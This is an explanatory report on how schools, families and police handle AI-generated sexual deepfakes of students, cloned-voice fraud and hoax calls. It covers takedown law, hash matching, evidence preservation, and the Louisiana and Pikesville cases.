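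Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, examined how adults report such images on seven services. They found that most platforms keep a reported image visible while they decide whether to remove it, and some hide it only from the person who reported it. A victim can therefore believe that an image is gone when her classmates can still see it. The safest check is to ask the platform to confirm in writing that it has removed the image for everyone. FTC guidance encourages platforms to give each request a number and to tell people the result.

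Families should be wary of paying for help. In October 2026 the FTC sued an operator called Digital Forensics, alleging that it misled victims of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) into thinking it would identify the criminals and end the attacks (FTC, 2026). A federal court temporarily halted the operator's activities. Schools can send home the FTC's free one-page handout. According to *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (FTC, 2026), the agency also planned a December session on the Act for librarians.

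### Matching copies without sending the picture

A request under the Act deals with an image on one platform. Hash matching is meant to catch the same image when somebody uploads it elsewhere. A girl opens NCMEC's Take It Down service on the device that holds the picture and selects the file. The service calculates a hash and NCMEC adds it to a list for participating companies, while the picture stays on her device. The companies compare uploads with the list and can remove any match. Adults can also use the service for pictures that show them before they turned 18.

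In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos, according to NCMEC. The figures do not separate fakes from real photos. They also do not show how many hashes matched anything, so they are a better measure of demand for the service than of its success.

StopNCII, run by Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, does the same for images of people aged 18 and over, so it is the right tool when the victim is a teacher. By November 2025 it was protecting 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had handled more than 785,000 cases since 2021, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

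Hash matching has several limits. Companies join voluntarily, and a company that cannot read encrypted messages cannot check them against a list of hashes. The simplest kind of hash changes completely with any change to the file. Other kinds tolerate resizing or compression but may still miss a heavily cropped copy. A second fake made from the same photo has a new hash. The most awkward limit in a school case is that the service needs the file, which the girl in the image often does not have. She should not ask a friend to send it, because the friend would be distributing what may be CSAM.

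NCMEC can help even if the girl doesn't have a copy of the image. If she or her parents report the web address to the CyberTipline, NCMEC staff can review the image and send the host company notices until the company deals with it. They also do this for some nude or suggestive pictures of identified child victims that don't qualify as CSAM, so a topless fake may be covered. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images or videos.

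That average is about 14 hours longer than the Act now allows, but it dates from before the removal duty began and covers only NCMEC's own notices, not the Take It Down service. A few very slow companies could also have raised it. But NCMEC lists notices that did not lead to removal separately, so the average probably leaves out the sites that were least responsive to notices.

In Britain, adults can ask the Revenge Porn Helpline to report images for them. It reported more than 20,800 images in 2025, and over 94% of them were removed, according to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*. These figures are self-reported, as SWGfL is the charity that runs the helpline. Under-18s use Report Remove. They sign in through Childline, a counselling service for children, so they can also talk to a counsellor, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*.

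### Keeping evidence when nobody may keep the image

Removing an image can destroy evidence of who posted it. An adult victim can preserve that evidence by taking screenshots that show the picture, the account name and the date before she files her removal request. Nobody at home or at school, including the child's parents, can safely do that with a sexual image of a minor. The Take It Down Act's exception for good-faith reports does not apply to CSAM charges, so it would not protect a counsellor who forwarded the picture to the principal.

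The family or the school should instead rely on a written note like the one a teacher makes on the first day, adding the web address of the post itself, its date and time, and any caption. If the girl already has a copy on her phone, she should leave it there, show it only to the police, and ask them what to do with it. She should also ask them whether she may use the file to create a hash before anyone deletes it or takes the phone.

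Unlike the family, an officer can lawfully open the link, record the post and send the platform a preservation request the same day. Police should do this before the platform acts on the removal request, and they can tell the family when it is done. If the family has already filed a removal request, the request number helps the officer and the platform identify the same image.

A company that reports CSAM to the CyberTipline must keep a copy for a year, which provides some backup. The removal request should therefore give the girl's age, and the family should also use the platform's option for reporting child sexual abuse. This backup is less reliable for a fake that shows only nudity, because a moderator may decide that it isn't CSAM and delete it without reporting it. The Act doesn't require the company to keep a copy in that case.

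Waiting for the police is also risky, because strangers can copy a public post at any time. A family might reasonably give an officer two or three hours to send the preservation request. If nobody can send it by then, the family should file the removal request anyway. The platform's copy may be lost, but detectives can still look for the picture on students' phones, and for most victims having the picture online another night is worse than a weaker case.

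### One fake in several places

Imagine that on a Friday evening a boy uses a nudify website on a 15-year-old classmate's photo and posts the result to a private group chat of twelve students. On Sunday someone in the chat posts it to a public social media account. The girl hears about both posts on Monday morning.

| Copy | What can reach it | Where that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify site's server | Request under the Act | The site may ignore it or deny that the Act applies |
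| Phones of the boy and the others | Police, parents, the students themselves | Somebody may keep a hidden copy |
| Group chat | Request under the Act, or a report by a member | The girl can't see the chat |
| Public post | Request under the Act, NCMEC notice | The platform may be slow |
| Later uploads elsewhere | Hash matching | The site may not take part, or the copy may look different |
| Search results | The search engine's own removal form | The page itself stays online |

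The public post comes first because it can spread furthest. Once the police have sent their preservation request, the girl's mother files a removal request under the Act, gives her daughter's age and saves the request number. She then reports the post's web address to the CyberTipline. If the platform accepts the removal request at noon on Monday, it has until noon on Wednesday to remove the post.

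Images posted in a group chat are harder to get removed. A company could argue that posting to a private chat is not publication, as a defence lawyer might in a criminal case. That argument would be risky, because the FTC's guidance lists messages among the places where victims may find such images. In practice, the larger problem is finding the image. Indicator notes that much of this material circulates in private groups that victims cannot get into. A friend in the chat can report the image from inside the app, or give the girl the group's name and the sender's username, without sending her the picture. If the messages have already disappeared, as they soon do on Snapchat, the platform may have nothing left to remove, and the remaining copies are on students' phones.

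If neither the girl nor anyone helping her has the file, she can't use the Take It Down service herself. But the social media company's CyberTipline report should include the file. NCMEC can add the image's hash to the list of confirmed CSAM that it shares with companies once analysts have reviewed the image at least three times. The FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes of images they have removed.

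On Wednesday afternoon, if the post is still up, the mother complains to the FTC. The form covers up to five images on one platform, and she can download a copy of her complaint. A counsellor could file it for her with her permission. The complaint will not remove the picture, because only platforms can do that, but it gives the agency evidence against a company that ignores removal requests. Meanwhile, NCMEC's notices are more likely to get the picture taken down.

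Some sites ignore all removal requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one deepfake site that appears to ignore both copyright requests and requests under the Act. The anonymous message board 4chan explains how to submit both, but it is less clear whether it complies. If the picture reaches such a site, asking search engines to remove the page from their results at least makes it harder for a future employer to find by searching her name.

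### Whether the rule invites false requests

The Act penalizes platforms for leaving an image up but does not penalize people for making dishonest removal requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, warned that this makes the Act "highly susceptible to abuse", as Harlan and colleagues report. Pfefferkorn adds that the Act gives users no right of appeal and protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith. She expects platforms to remove first and "ask questions never", and worries most about the effect on trans people, sex workers who post consensual pictures of themselves, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself.

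A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to remove posts is. If a doubtful post is worth a dollar to a company, and the FTC pursues one in every hundred valid requests that the company ignores, the company saves money by removing the post whenever the chance that the request is valid is above about 1 in 530. It would save even more by removing posts without paying anyone to review the requests.

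Supporters of the Act can reply that platforms ignored victims when no law backed their requests. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an audit of X in which University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others within three weeks. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the audit tested only one platform, in 2024. Copyright law also exposes companies to lawsuits from any rights holder, whereas the Act relies on one agency to enforce it. Qiwei Li, who led the study, thinks legal pressure could make the Act work but worries about what else platforms will remove.

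Some victims can still file a copyright complaint, since whoever took the original photo usually owns the rights to it. This helps a girl whose selfie was altered more than one whose yearbook portrait belongs to a photographer. Platforms may pass the complaint, including the sender's name, to the person who posted the image.

The Act limits mistaken removals a little by requiring a signed statement of good faith and protecting a platform only if the facts make unlawful publication apparent. These conditions may do little to restrain a company that has thousands of requests and two days to answer them. The risk of mistaken removal is a much weaker objection in school cases. An adult may lawfully post a nude photo of herself, and removing it by mistake silences her, but there is seldom a lawful reason for a sexual picture of a recognisable 15-year-old to be online.

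Congress could reduce false removal requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act without lengthening the deadline. Copyright law penalises people who knowingly send false notices and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. Congress could add both rules to the Act for images of adults, but only the penalty for images of minors, so that someone who posted a picture of a minor could not get it restored by disputing the request. Reducing false requests would also help victims. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that such requests threaten the Act's credibility as a remedy for them.

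Nobody outside the companies yet knows how common false requests are. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures, so Pfefferkorn has asked them to do so voluntarily by the end of 2026. The figures she wants include the number of requests received, requests rejected, requests concerning minors and removals later reversed. The number of reversals would be the most useful for judging the objection, though a platform that offers no appeals will reverse very few removals.

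## Discipline, criminal charges and support for the students harmed

After an incident, a school has to decide what to do about the student who made or shared the image, and how the girls in it can keep coming to class. Police and prosecutors decide separately whether to bring charges. In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, in 2025, the school district expelled one of the girls and the sheriff's detectives charged two of the boys.

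### The options

A principal can suspend a student within a day, once the student has heard the accusation and had a chance to answer it. A suspension gives the school time to investigate, but the boy is usually back within two weeks, often in the same classes as the girls he targeted. Expulsion lasts longer and requires a hearing, which in Louisiana the superintendent or a deputy must hold within 15 school days. Louisiana law reserves expulsion for serious cases involving weapons, drugs or danger to students and staff, according to Loyola University New Orleans' *Expulsions*, part of a manual for volunteer lawyers. Those criteria cover physical violence more clearly than they cover images.

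A district can also move the boy to another school, which separates the students quickly but does not protect his new classmates. Moving the girl takes her away from her friends. Louisiana's bullying statute, part of *Title 17. Education*, gives a right to transfer only to the victim's family, and only after the school has failed to investigate at least four reports.

In a restorative process, a trained facilitator helps the boy understand what he did, lets the girl speak to him if she wants to, and works out how he can make amends. Pfefferkorn's team at Stanford includes this among a school's options, along with suspension and expulsion. The girl must be able to refuse without consequence. If the school is handling the case under Title IX, the 2020 rule allows an informal settlement only after a formal complaint and if both sides consent in writing.

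Prosecutors and juvenile probation officers can offer diversion, which means holding back charges while the boy meets conditions such as counselling, community service and staying away from the girls. If he meets them, he has no court finding against him. Otherwise a juvenile court judge decides whether he committed the offence, and can order probation, payments to victims or, less often, custody. A boy on diversion may also be suspended from school.

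### Sixth Ward Middle School, August 2025

Sixth Ward Middle School is in Thibodaux, about 45 miles southwest of New Orleans. In *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed the case for the Associated Press, partly from a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing.

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August, three girls went to the guidance counsellor about rumours that boys were sharing nude pictures. One of them, a 13-year-old eighth grader, had come to support her friends and did not yet know there were pictures of her too. None of the girls had seen the images, but they had heard about them from boys. The girls named a classmate and two students from other schools.

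Administrators and the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school questioned students, and the deputy searched social media. They found nothing, and nobody confessed. The girl's father said the counsellor's account that morning led him to think it was "just hearsay and rumors". More girls came forward during the day, while other students taunted the 13-year-old about her body. In the afternoon she asked to phone her father, and she says staff refused. One of her lawyers told the school board that staff replied, "We don't need to get parents involved right now", according to Louisiana Radio Network. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled."

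The principal, Danielle Coriell, checked again at 2 p.m. and still knew of no pictures. About 15 minutes later the girl boarded her bus, where the classmate she and her friends had named was showing fake nudes to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account. The superintendent, Jarod Martin, later said bus video showed at least six students circulating the images. The girl slapped the boy twice. Two classmates then hit him, and she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him.

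A video of the fight appeared on Facebook, where many people demanded that the school punish the attackers. The sheriff and the superintendent described the investigation in a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, 2025). Deputies and detectives took statements about the fight and obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts. They found AI-generated nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults while investigating the fight, not the girls' reports.

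On 15 September detectives charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-created images, according to WBRZ's *Middle school student charged for allegedly sharing explicit photos of other students* (2025). A disciplinary panel heard the girl's case the same day and expelled her. The district had sought a full semester, or 89 school days, although she had no earlier disciplinary record. In December detectives brought identical charges against a second boy. The sheriff's office said the girl was not charged because of the "totality of the circumstances".

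At the alternative school she skipped meals and stopped doing her online assignments. Her father said nobody noticed at first, and he got her into therapy for depression and anxiety. Parents have five days to appeal, but Loyola's manual gives no deadline for a school board to hear the appeal. Her lawyers appealed, and the board set its hearing seven weeks later. By then she had been away long enough to return on probation, but the district wanted her to stay at the alternative school for another 12 weeks because of the assignments she had missed.

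Martin told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". One board member, Henry Lafont, said he disliked much of what the video showed but was also considering "what she went through all day". On 5 November the board let the student return immediately but, according to KPEL, kept the expulsion on her record. Her probation ran until 29 January and barred her from dances, sports and clubs.

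The district has not said how it disciplined the boys, citing student privacy law, and Coriell refused to answer that question at the hearing. The family's lawyer said the charged boy had moved to another school without a suspension or expulsion, according to CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*. Martin said that staff had followed every protocol and that the public had heard a one-sided story. The family said in November 2025 that it would sue the district in federal court, but no such suit seems to have become public.

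### The bus home

A different rule would have changed the result at about 2 p.m., when staff dismissed students as usual. The sheriff and superintendent defend that decision on the grounds that nobody had found a picture and nothing suggested violence. Those were good reasons not to punish the boy yet, but they did not justify putting him on the same bus as a girl who had spent the day reporting him. Separating the two students for one trip would not have punished either of them.

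The school did at least what Louisiana's rules required. Under the bullying statute, a school must begin investigating by the next school day and finish within ten school days of the written report. Sixth Ward began within hours. The statute does not require staff to separate the students during the investigation. It also defines bullying as repeated behaviour, so a single picture might not count.

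A better rule would apply whenever a student reports that someone has a sexual picture of her or her friends, real or fake. Before the end of that school day, staff would phone her parents, offer to let them collect her, and keep her away from anyone she had named, including on the bus. That would probably have prevented the fight on 26 August and therefore the expulsion. The phone call matters more than separating the students on the bus, because several others on board had the pictures too. Her father had heard only about rumours that morning, and a second call would have told him that his daughter was now one of the victims and wanted to talk to him.

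Coriell told the hearing, "Kids lie a lot." Some accusations will be false, but a boy wrongly accused under this rule would only have to get home a different way once. If a rural school has only one bus and a parent can't leave work, the school would need another arrangement, such as putting a staff member on board. The rule would not have helped find the images, and without the fight, detectives might have taken longer to seek warrants.

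The expulsion panel could also have limited the harm. State law did not require it to expel her, though it would have required the school to recommend expulsion if she had carried a gun. If the panel had been required to consider harassment that a student reported before a fight, it might have made in September the decision the board made in November, and she would have missed about three weeks at her school instead of ten.

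Louisiana's legislature responded to the case mainly with new offences and penalties. Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 782* (2026) also requires principals to tell students from sixth grade up about the crimes in the first five days of each school year, and parents must sign a form confirming they have understood. A separate law, in force since August 2026, bans students and staff from using deepfakes to harass a student, according to Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026). The law lets the state education board write rules to carry out the ban, which the board could use to require schools to separate students on the day of a report.

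### Whether to charge minors

The girl's father told legislators that "a felony classification sends a real message", according to WBRZ's *House panel advances bill to criminalize deepfake images of minors* (2026). 2 News' *AI Abuse Images Pennsylvania School* (2026) reports that many of the victims in Lancaster also called for the toughest sentence. After a school's inaction and a long investigation, a charge showed them that an authority believed them. Unlike a school, a judge can also bar a boy from contacting the girls outside school and make him pay towards their counselling.

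Pfefferkorn argues that criminal law is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" for minors. She wants states to put behavioural interventions ahead of punishment and to base them on child development, care for victims' trauma and fairness in education. She notes that most states that have criminalised AI-generated CSAM have not settled how schools should handle children who make it. The Stanford researchers also consider the criminal justice system unprepared for child offenders.

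The Lancaster case supports part of her criticism, since more than two years passed between the first tip and the sentence. Prosecutors sought harsher penalties, including detention, according to The American Bazaar, but the judge chose probation. Neither boy apologised in court, News From The States reports. A diversion programme could have imposed nearly the same conditions within weeks, and could have required an apology if the girls wanted one.

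People who oppose charges can also pressure victims not to pursue them. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) describes a lawsuit that two young women filed in October against the Davis School District. They allege that their principal told one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". No court has tested the claim yet. Whatever a principal thinks about prosecution, police or a prosecutor should explain the options to the family.

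Louisiana's new law shows how difficult it is to write a penalty that suits both adults and children. Act 782 raised the maximum sentence for spreading an AI-made nude of someone under 17 from six months to five years, and made possessing one a crime with the same five-year maximum. It exempts people who receive such an image without wanting it. It sends cases against offenders under 14 to the Children's Code provisions on families who need services, which are separate from those on delinquency. It does the same for anyone under 17 charged under the state's sexting law with using such an image to harass someone. Authorities have not published the ages of the Sixth Ward boys, but if they were 13, the new felony sentences would not have applied to them.

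The law leaves a gap for slightly older students. The sexting provision does not cover a 15-year-old who keeps a fake nude out of curiosity, with no wish to harass anyone. The new possession offence does, and it has no special rule for his age, so on paper he faces a heavier charge than a more malicious boy would. A juvenile court would normally hear his case. Meghan Garvey of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers told WBRZ that the district attorney would have discretion when the accused is a minor, but this is a weak safeguard because two offices may use that discretion differently. Legislators could close the gap by sending every first offence by someone under 17 through the same family services process.

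The family's lawyer, Gregory Miller, wants software companies held liable as well (Curtis, 2026, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*). That liability would fall on the supplier instead of the child, though Minnesota's experience suggests the companies would fight it in court.

### Known outcomes and reoffending

Littlehales (2026) reported in *Parents* in July that a teenager in Knightdale, North Carolina, faced several sexual exploitation charges over altered images of girls. In November, Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* reported that boys at Marvin Ridge Middle School, also in North Carolina, faced juvenile charges over fake images made from a softball photo of girls aged 13 and 14.

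| Case | Known school response | Known police or court response |
|---|---|---|
| Beverly Hills, California, 2024 | Board expelled five students | Not public |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 2023–26 | Boy removed from school | Two boys got six months' probation, 60 hours' service and a $12,000 payment each |
| Council Rock, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Not public | Court found two boys delinquent, according to parents |
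| Sixth Ward, Louisiana, 2025 | Expelled a targeted girl; the charged boy changed schools, according to her lawyer | Detectives charged two boys with ten counts each; outcome not public |
| Radnor, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Not public | Police charged one student with harassment |
| Knightdale, North Carolina, 2026 | Not public | Several sexual exploitation charges |
| Marvin Ridge, North Carolina, 2026 | Not public | Juvenile charges |

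Similar conduct has led to anything from a harassment charge to 59 felony counts. The differences reflect the number of victims, the state of the evidence and local attitudes. The table overstates how often police bring charges, because cases that schools settle quietly rarely make the news. It also can't show whether any of these boys did it again.

Research on older offences gives some guidance. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2012), in *How Often Are Teens Arrested for Sexting?*, surveyed a national sample of US police agencies about sexual images that minors had made of themselves or other minors. They estimated that police handled 3,477 such cases in 2008 and 2009. In cases involving only young people, police made an arrest 36% of the time when one of them had acted maliciously or without consent, and 18% of the time when none had.

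*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 randomised trials, covering 7,304 young offenders, that compared formal processing in the juvenile system with release or diversion to services. Formal processing did not reduce later offending and, on average, slightly increased it. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the offenders studied, but most had committed ordinary and fairly minor offences, and many of the trials are decades old.

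*Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates* (Caldwell, 2016) pooled data on more than 33,000 young people whom courts had dealt with for sexual offences. About 5% came to the authorities' attention for another sexual offence over an average of roughly five years, and the rate was below 3% in the studies since 2000. These rates miss unreported offences, and a fake nude is easier to make and hide than most of the offences studied. Still, they give little support to the idea that a boy who makes a fake nude is likely to become a lifelong offender.

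The evidence as a whole favours diversion for a first offence by a young teenager who stops and cooperates. Charges make more sense when a boy continues after a warning, threatens the girls, sells the images or targets dozens of people over months, as the Lancaster boys did. Police should investigate fully either way, because they can't tell the two kinds of case apart without warrants. None of the studies measured whether diversion satisfies victims. A prosecutor who chooses it should explain the conditions to the victims before the boy signs the agreement.

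### What the girls need

Sergio Alexander, a research associate at Texas Christian University who has written on deepfakes, says many victims become depressed and anxious, partly because a convincing image can resurface and they can't prove it is false (Hollingsworth, 2026, *AP report*). In the Lancaster case, girls who chose to speak in court described anxiety attacks, a loss of trust and trouble concentrating on school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other victims may have coped better or worse.

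Surveys of adults have found similar results. *Nonconsensual Pornography Among U.S. Adults* (Ruvalcaba and Eaton, 2020) surveyed 3,044 people, about one in 12 of whom said somebody had shared a sexual image of them without consent. Women in that group reported lower wellbeing and more physical symptoms than other women. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show that the images caused the difference, since people who are already unhappy may be easier targets. It also covered only adults, and mainly real photos. A study that compared students targeted with fakes to similar classmates over a year or two would be much more informative.

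Schools can provide the basics without waiting for one. The girl should be able to choose who interviews her and have a parent there. In Radnor, male administrators interviewed girls alone. Louisiana's statute requires a school to notify a parent before it interviews anyone under 18 in a bullying investigation, and to let the parent attend. If the school can't reach the parent after three attempts in 48 hours, it may go ahead. Other states could copy that rule, provided schools separate the students first and don't treat the 48 hours as a reason to do nothing.

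The school has to keep the boy and girl apart until the case ends, and the boy should be the one who changes classes, lunch period or bus unless the girl prefers to move. The school also needs to watch how other students treat her. The Marvin Ridge mothers say the school's and community's response left their daughters isolated. Friends of an accused boy may blame the girl who reported him. Louisiana's statute forbids retaliation against anyone who reports bullying in good faith.

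Louisiana Department of Education's *Reporting and Investigating Bullying* says schools must tell parents about counselling options, but families may still have to find and pay for a therapist themselves. The two Lancaster boys each had to pay $12,000, which together comes to about $400 for each of the 60 victims, enough for perhaps three private sessions. A school can also offer free sessions with its own counsellor and ask one adult to check a victim's attendance and work every week. At Lafourche's alternative school, such a check could have caught the missing assignments within days.

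### What a school may tell families

The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars schools that receive federal education money from releasing a student's records without consent. It limits what they can say about the boy's punishment, but it doesn't require silence about the incident. A school can tell all families that students have reported fake sexual images of classmates, that police are investigating, whom to contact, and what the police want students who have the images to do. In a small school, even a grade and a bus route may identify someone, so a second person should check the message for such details. The message also shouldn't assure families that the images are gone, an assurance Westfield's principal gave.

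The girl's parents can learn more. The U.S. Department of Education has long held that a school may tell a harassed student about a penalty that directly concerns her, such as an order that the boy stay away from her. Louisiana's statute also requires schools to tell the person who complained what the investigation found and that the school has acted, where the law allows. After a formal Title IX complaint, the 2020 rule requires the school to send both sides a written decision that includes any penalty. A family whose school keeps citing privacy law in response to its questions therefore has reason to ask whether a formal complaint would get it an answer.

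Saying nothing in public can also do harm. The sheriff and superintendent in Lafourche issued their joint statement on 13 November, 11 weeks after the fight, to correct what they called rumours and misinformation. In the first days, much of the public knew the girl only from a video of her hitting a boy. A short notice on 27 August that the school was investigating reports of fake nudes would have named nobody and given people a reason to wait before judging her. Linking the notice to the fight would have needed her parents' agreement, because it would have told the whole parish that she was probably in the pictures.

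## Fake recordings, cloned voices and threats of violence

Responders have more freedom when a fake isn't sexual. Anyone may lawfully keep a copy of a faked recording, so a school can save the file, play it to the person it imitates and send it to an expert. But responders also have less help, because the Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to remove such a recording and the CyberTipline doesn't handle it. The person imitated often needs a public correction, whereas a girl in a fake nude usually wants as few people as possible to hear about it.

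### Pikesville High School, January 2024

On the evening of 16 January 2024, three staff members at Pikesville High School, in Baltimore County, Maryland, received an email with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". The attached clip sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, insulting Black students, the local Jewish community and some of his own staff. One teacher forwarded it to a student who she knew would spread it, and also to the media and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. By the next day it had spread widely on social media, partly through a popular Instagram account about Baltimore crime.

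The district removed Eiswert from the school at once. Callers overwhelmed the front desk, and police had to protect both the school and Eiswert's home after people threatened him. Teachers who believed the clip was genuine feared that someone had hidden recorders in the building, and one staff member took sensitive calls in a parked car. Superintendent Myriam Rogers called the comments "disturbing". She said the district had not verified the recording, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system over AI scandal*. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, found only one official, Billy Burke, the head of Eiswert's union, who publicly suggested that AI had made the recording.

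Eiswert had told detectives the same thing on the first day, and had named the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, as a suspect. Darien had put through a $1,916 payment to his roommate for coaching girls' soccer, which the roommate did not do. Eiswert had started an investigation into the payment and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract.

Police asked two academics to examine the audio. Catalin Grigoras, of the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had then edited the clip and added background noise for realism. Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Experts whom The Banner consulted in March noticed a flat tone, few breaths and an unusually clean background. They ran several detection programs, which consistently labelled the clip a fake,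 but they could not be completely sure.

These findings are not fully consistent. A clean background would be odd in a clip with added noise, and a splice could consist entirely of genuine speech. But all the experts agreed that the clip was not an unaltered recording of Eiswert talking, which mattered most to him. Because detection software is unreliable, police also needed evidence of who had made the clip.

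They got much of that from account records. Over two months, detectives sent subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile, according to an article republished by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. The email had come from a Gmail account in the name of "TJ Foust", and the account's recovery phone number was Darien's, WMAR reported. An IP address led to his grandmother's home in Los Angeles. School technology staff also found that Darien had searched for OpenAI tools on the school network on 18 and 19 December and 15 January, according to Law&Crime. Those searches were weak evidence, since many teachers were looking up ChatGPT that winter.

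The most direct evidence was on Darien's phone, which police seized when they searched his home on 7 March but could not open for nine months. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in 2023.

Without waiting for the phone, police arrested Darien on 25 April 2024, 14 weeks after the clip appeared, when he tried to board a flight to Houston. The charge that fitted best, disturbing school operations, carried at most six months in jail. Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, said that legislators might have to update the law. A year later Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but doesn't admit guilt. The judge sentenced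 him to four months.

Investigators also found evidence of much more serious crimes through the phone. In August 2026 Darien pleaded guilty in federal court to sexually exploiting a child and admitted exploiting eight minors (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Houston Man Pleads Guilty to Child Sexual Exploitation Charges*). All eight were boys aged 14 to 17. On 10 November a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison and 30 years of supervised release (WCBM, *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes*, 2026).

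Prosecutors say Darien's abuse of one boy took place between April 2023 and June 2024. If those dates are exact, the abuse continued for weeks after a court released him on bond, while police held the locked phone. Opening it sooner might not have protected the boy, but long waits for phone examinations can leave unreported crimes undiscovered.

Eiswert now runs a middle school elsewhere in the county. He sued the school system and Darien in January 2025, alleging that the system had refused to correct the record and had vetted Darien carelessly. The Banner had found at least 29 false claims in four of Darien's job applications. The parties settled that autumn and did not disclose the terms.

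### What a small department could have done alone

Baltimore County's police force has well over a thousand officers. A department of nine could still have done most of the work.

| Step at Pikesville | Could a department of nine do it? |
|---|---|
| Interview the principal and everyone who received the email | Yes, on the first day |
| Get the school's network records | Yes, because the school can hand them over |
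| Subpoena Google and the phone companies | Yes, through the county prosecutor |
| Search the home and seize devices | Yes, with a warrant and perhaps a neighbouring force |
| Judge the audio | No, but it can send the file to someone who can |
| Open the locked phone | No |

The steps in the first four rows identified Darien and supported his arrest. A small-town detective would have needed to send Google a preservation request on the first day and then keep up with the paperwork for two months alongside other cases. Many small departments would find the two months of paperwork harder than the request.

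The audio experts mattered more for clearing Eiswert than for catching Darien, and the school district could have helped Eiswert sooner. It told the public that it had not verified the recording, but in the same days it condemned what the voice said. A district in that position could announce that police are checking whether the clip is fake, and wait to comment on the words until it knows whether anyone spoke them. It may still have to keep the principal at home for safety, and it can give that as the reason.

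### Cloned voices and stolen money

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, Florida, answered a call that seemed to come from her daughter, who was sobbing. The caller said she had caused a crash while texting and had hurt a pregnant woman. A man claiming to be a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She gave the money to a driver who came to her house. When the callers asked for $30,000 more, people close to her phoned her real daughter, who was at work. Brightwell described the call to WFLA, a Tampa television station.

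The family believes the callers cloned the daughter's voice from videos online. That is plausible, but a frightened mother can also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's. The officer doesn't need to know which happened, because the method for recovering the money is the same. The officer should ask how and when the money was sent and where it was going, and take the full statement after someone has tried to stop the payment.

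| How the victim paid | Whom to call first | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Bank wire | The sending bank's fraud department, then the FBI | A recall or freeze, best within a day and seldom after three |
| Payment app | The app and the linked bank | A freeze, if the recipient hasn't moved the money |
| Gift cards | The company that issued them | A hold on any unspent balance |
| Cash by post or parcel service | The carrier | Interception before delivery |
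| Cash to a driver | Local police | Finding the driver, or waiting for a second collection |
| Cryptocurrency machine | The machine's operator | Sometimes a refund, under some states' laws |

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports online and has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2024 the team acted on about 3,000 complaints involving $848 million, and banks held $561 million, or 66%. That rate is encouraging for a resident who wired money a few hours ago, but many of the cases involved businesses that quickly noticed a large wire, so it is a poor guide to whether an older person who paid in cash will get the money back.

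The center counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. The total is a poor guide to how many families get calls like Brightwell's, because it covers all kinds of fraud, including fake investments, and depends on victims recognising that AI was involved. Many people deceived by a cloned voice would never know it was fake, and others may blame AI for an ordinary human impostor.

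If the scammers demand cash a second time, police have a chance to meet the collector. Officers should handle the meeting themselves and tell the victim to stay away, because the collector may be a driver who knows nothing about the fraud. In Ohio in March 2024, an 81-year-old man who had been threatened by scammers shot and killed an Uber driver they had sent to collect a package from him.

The bank teller was the last person who could have stopped Brightwell's withdrawal. Florida and many other states let banks delay a transaction if they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer. A police department can agree with local branches that tellers may phone the station if a customer gives an odd explanation for a large withdrawal, while the customer is still at the counter. Families can protect themselves more simply by agreeing on a password, or by hanging up and dialling the relative's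 usual number.

### Hoax threats and false emergency calls

Between August 2022 and January 2024, Alan Filion, a teenager in California, made more than 375 hoax calls about bombs and shootings at schools, colleges, places of worship and officials' homes around the United States. The technology site Motherboard reported in 2023 that Torswats, a seller of such calls, used a computer-generated voice. Investigators later linked that name to Filion. In February 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

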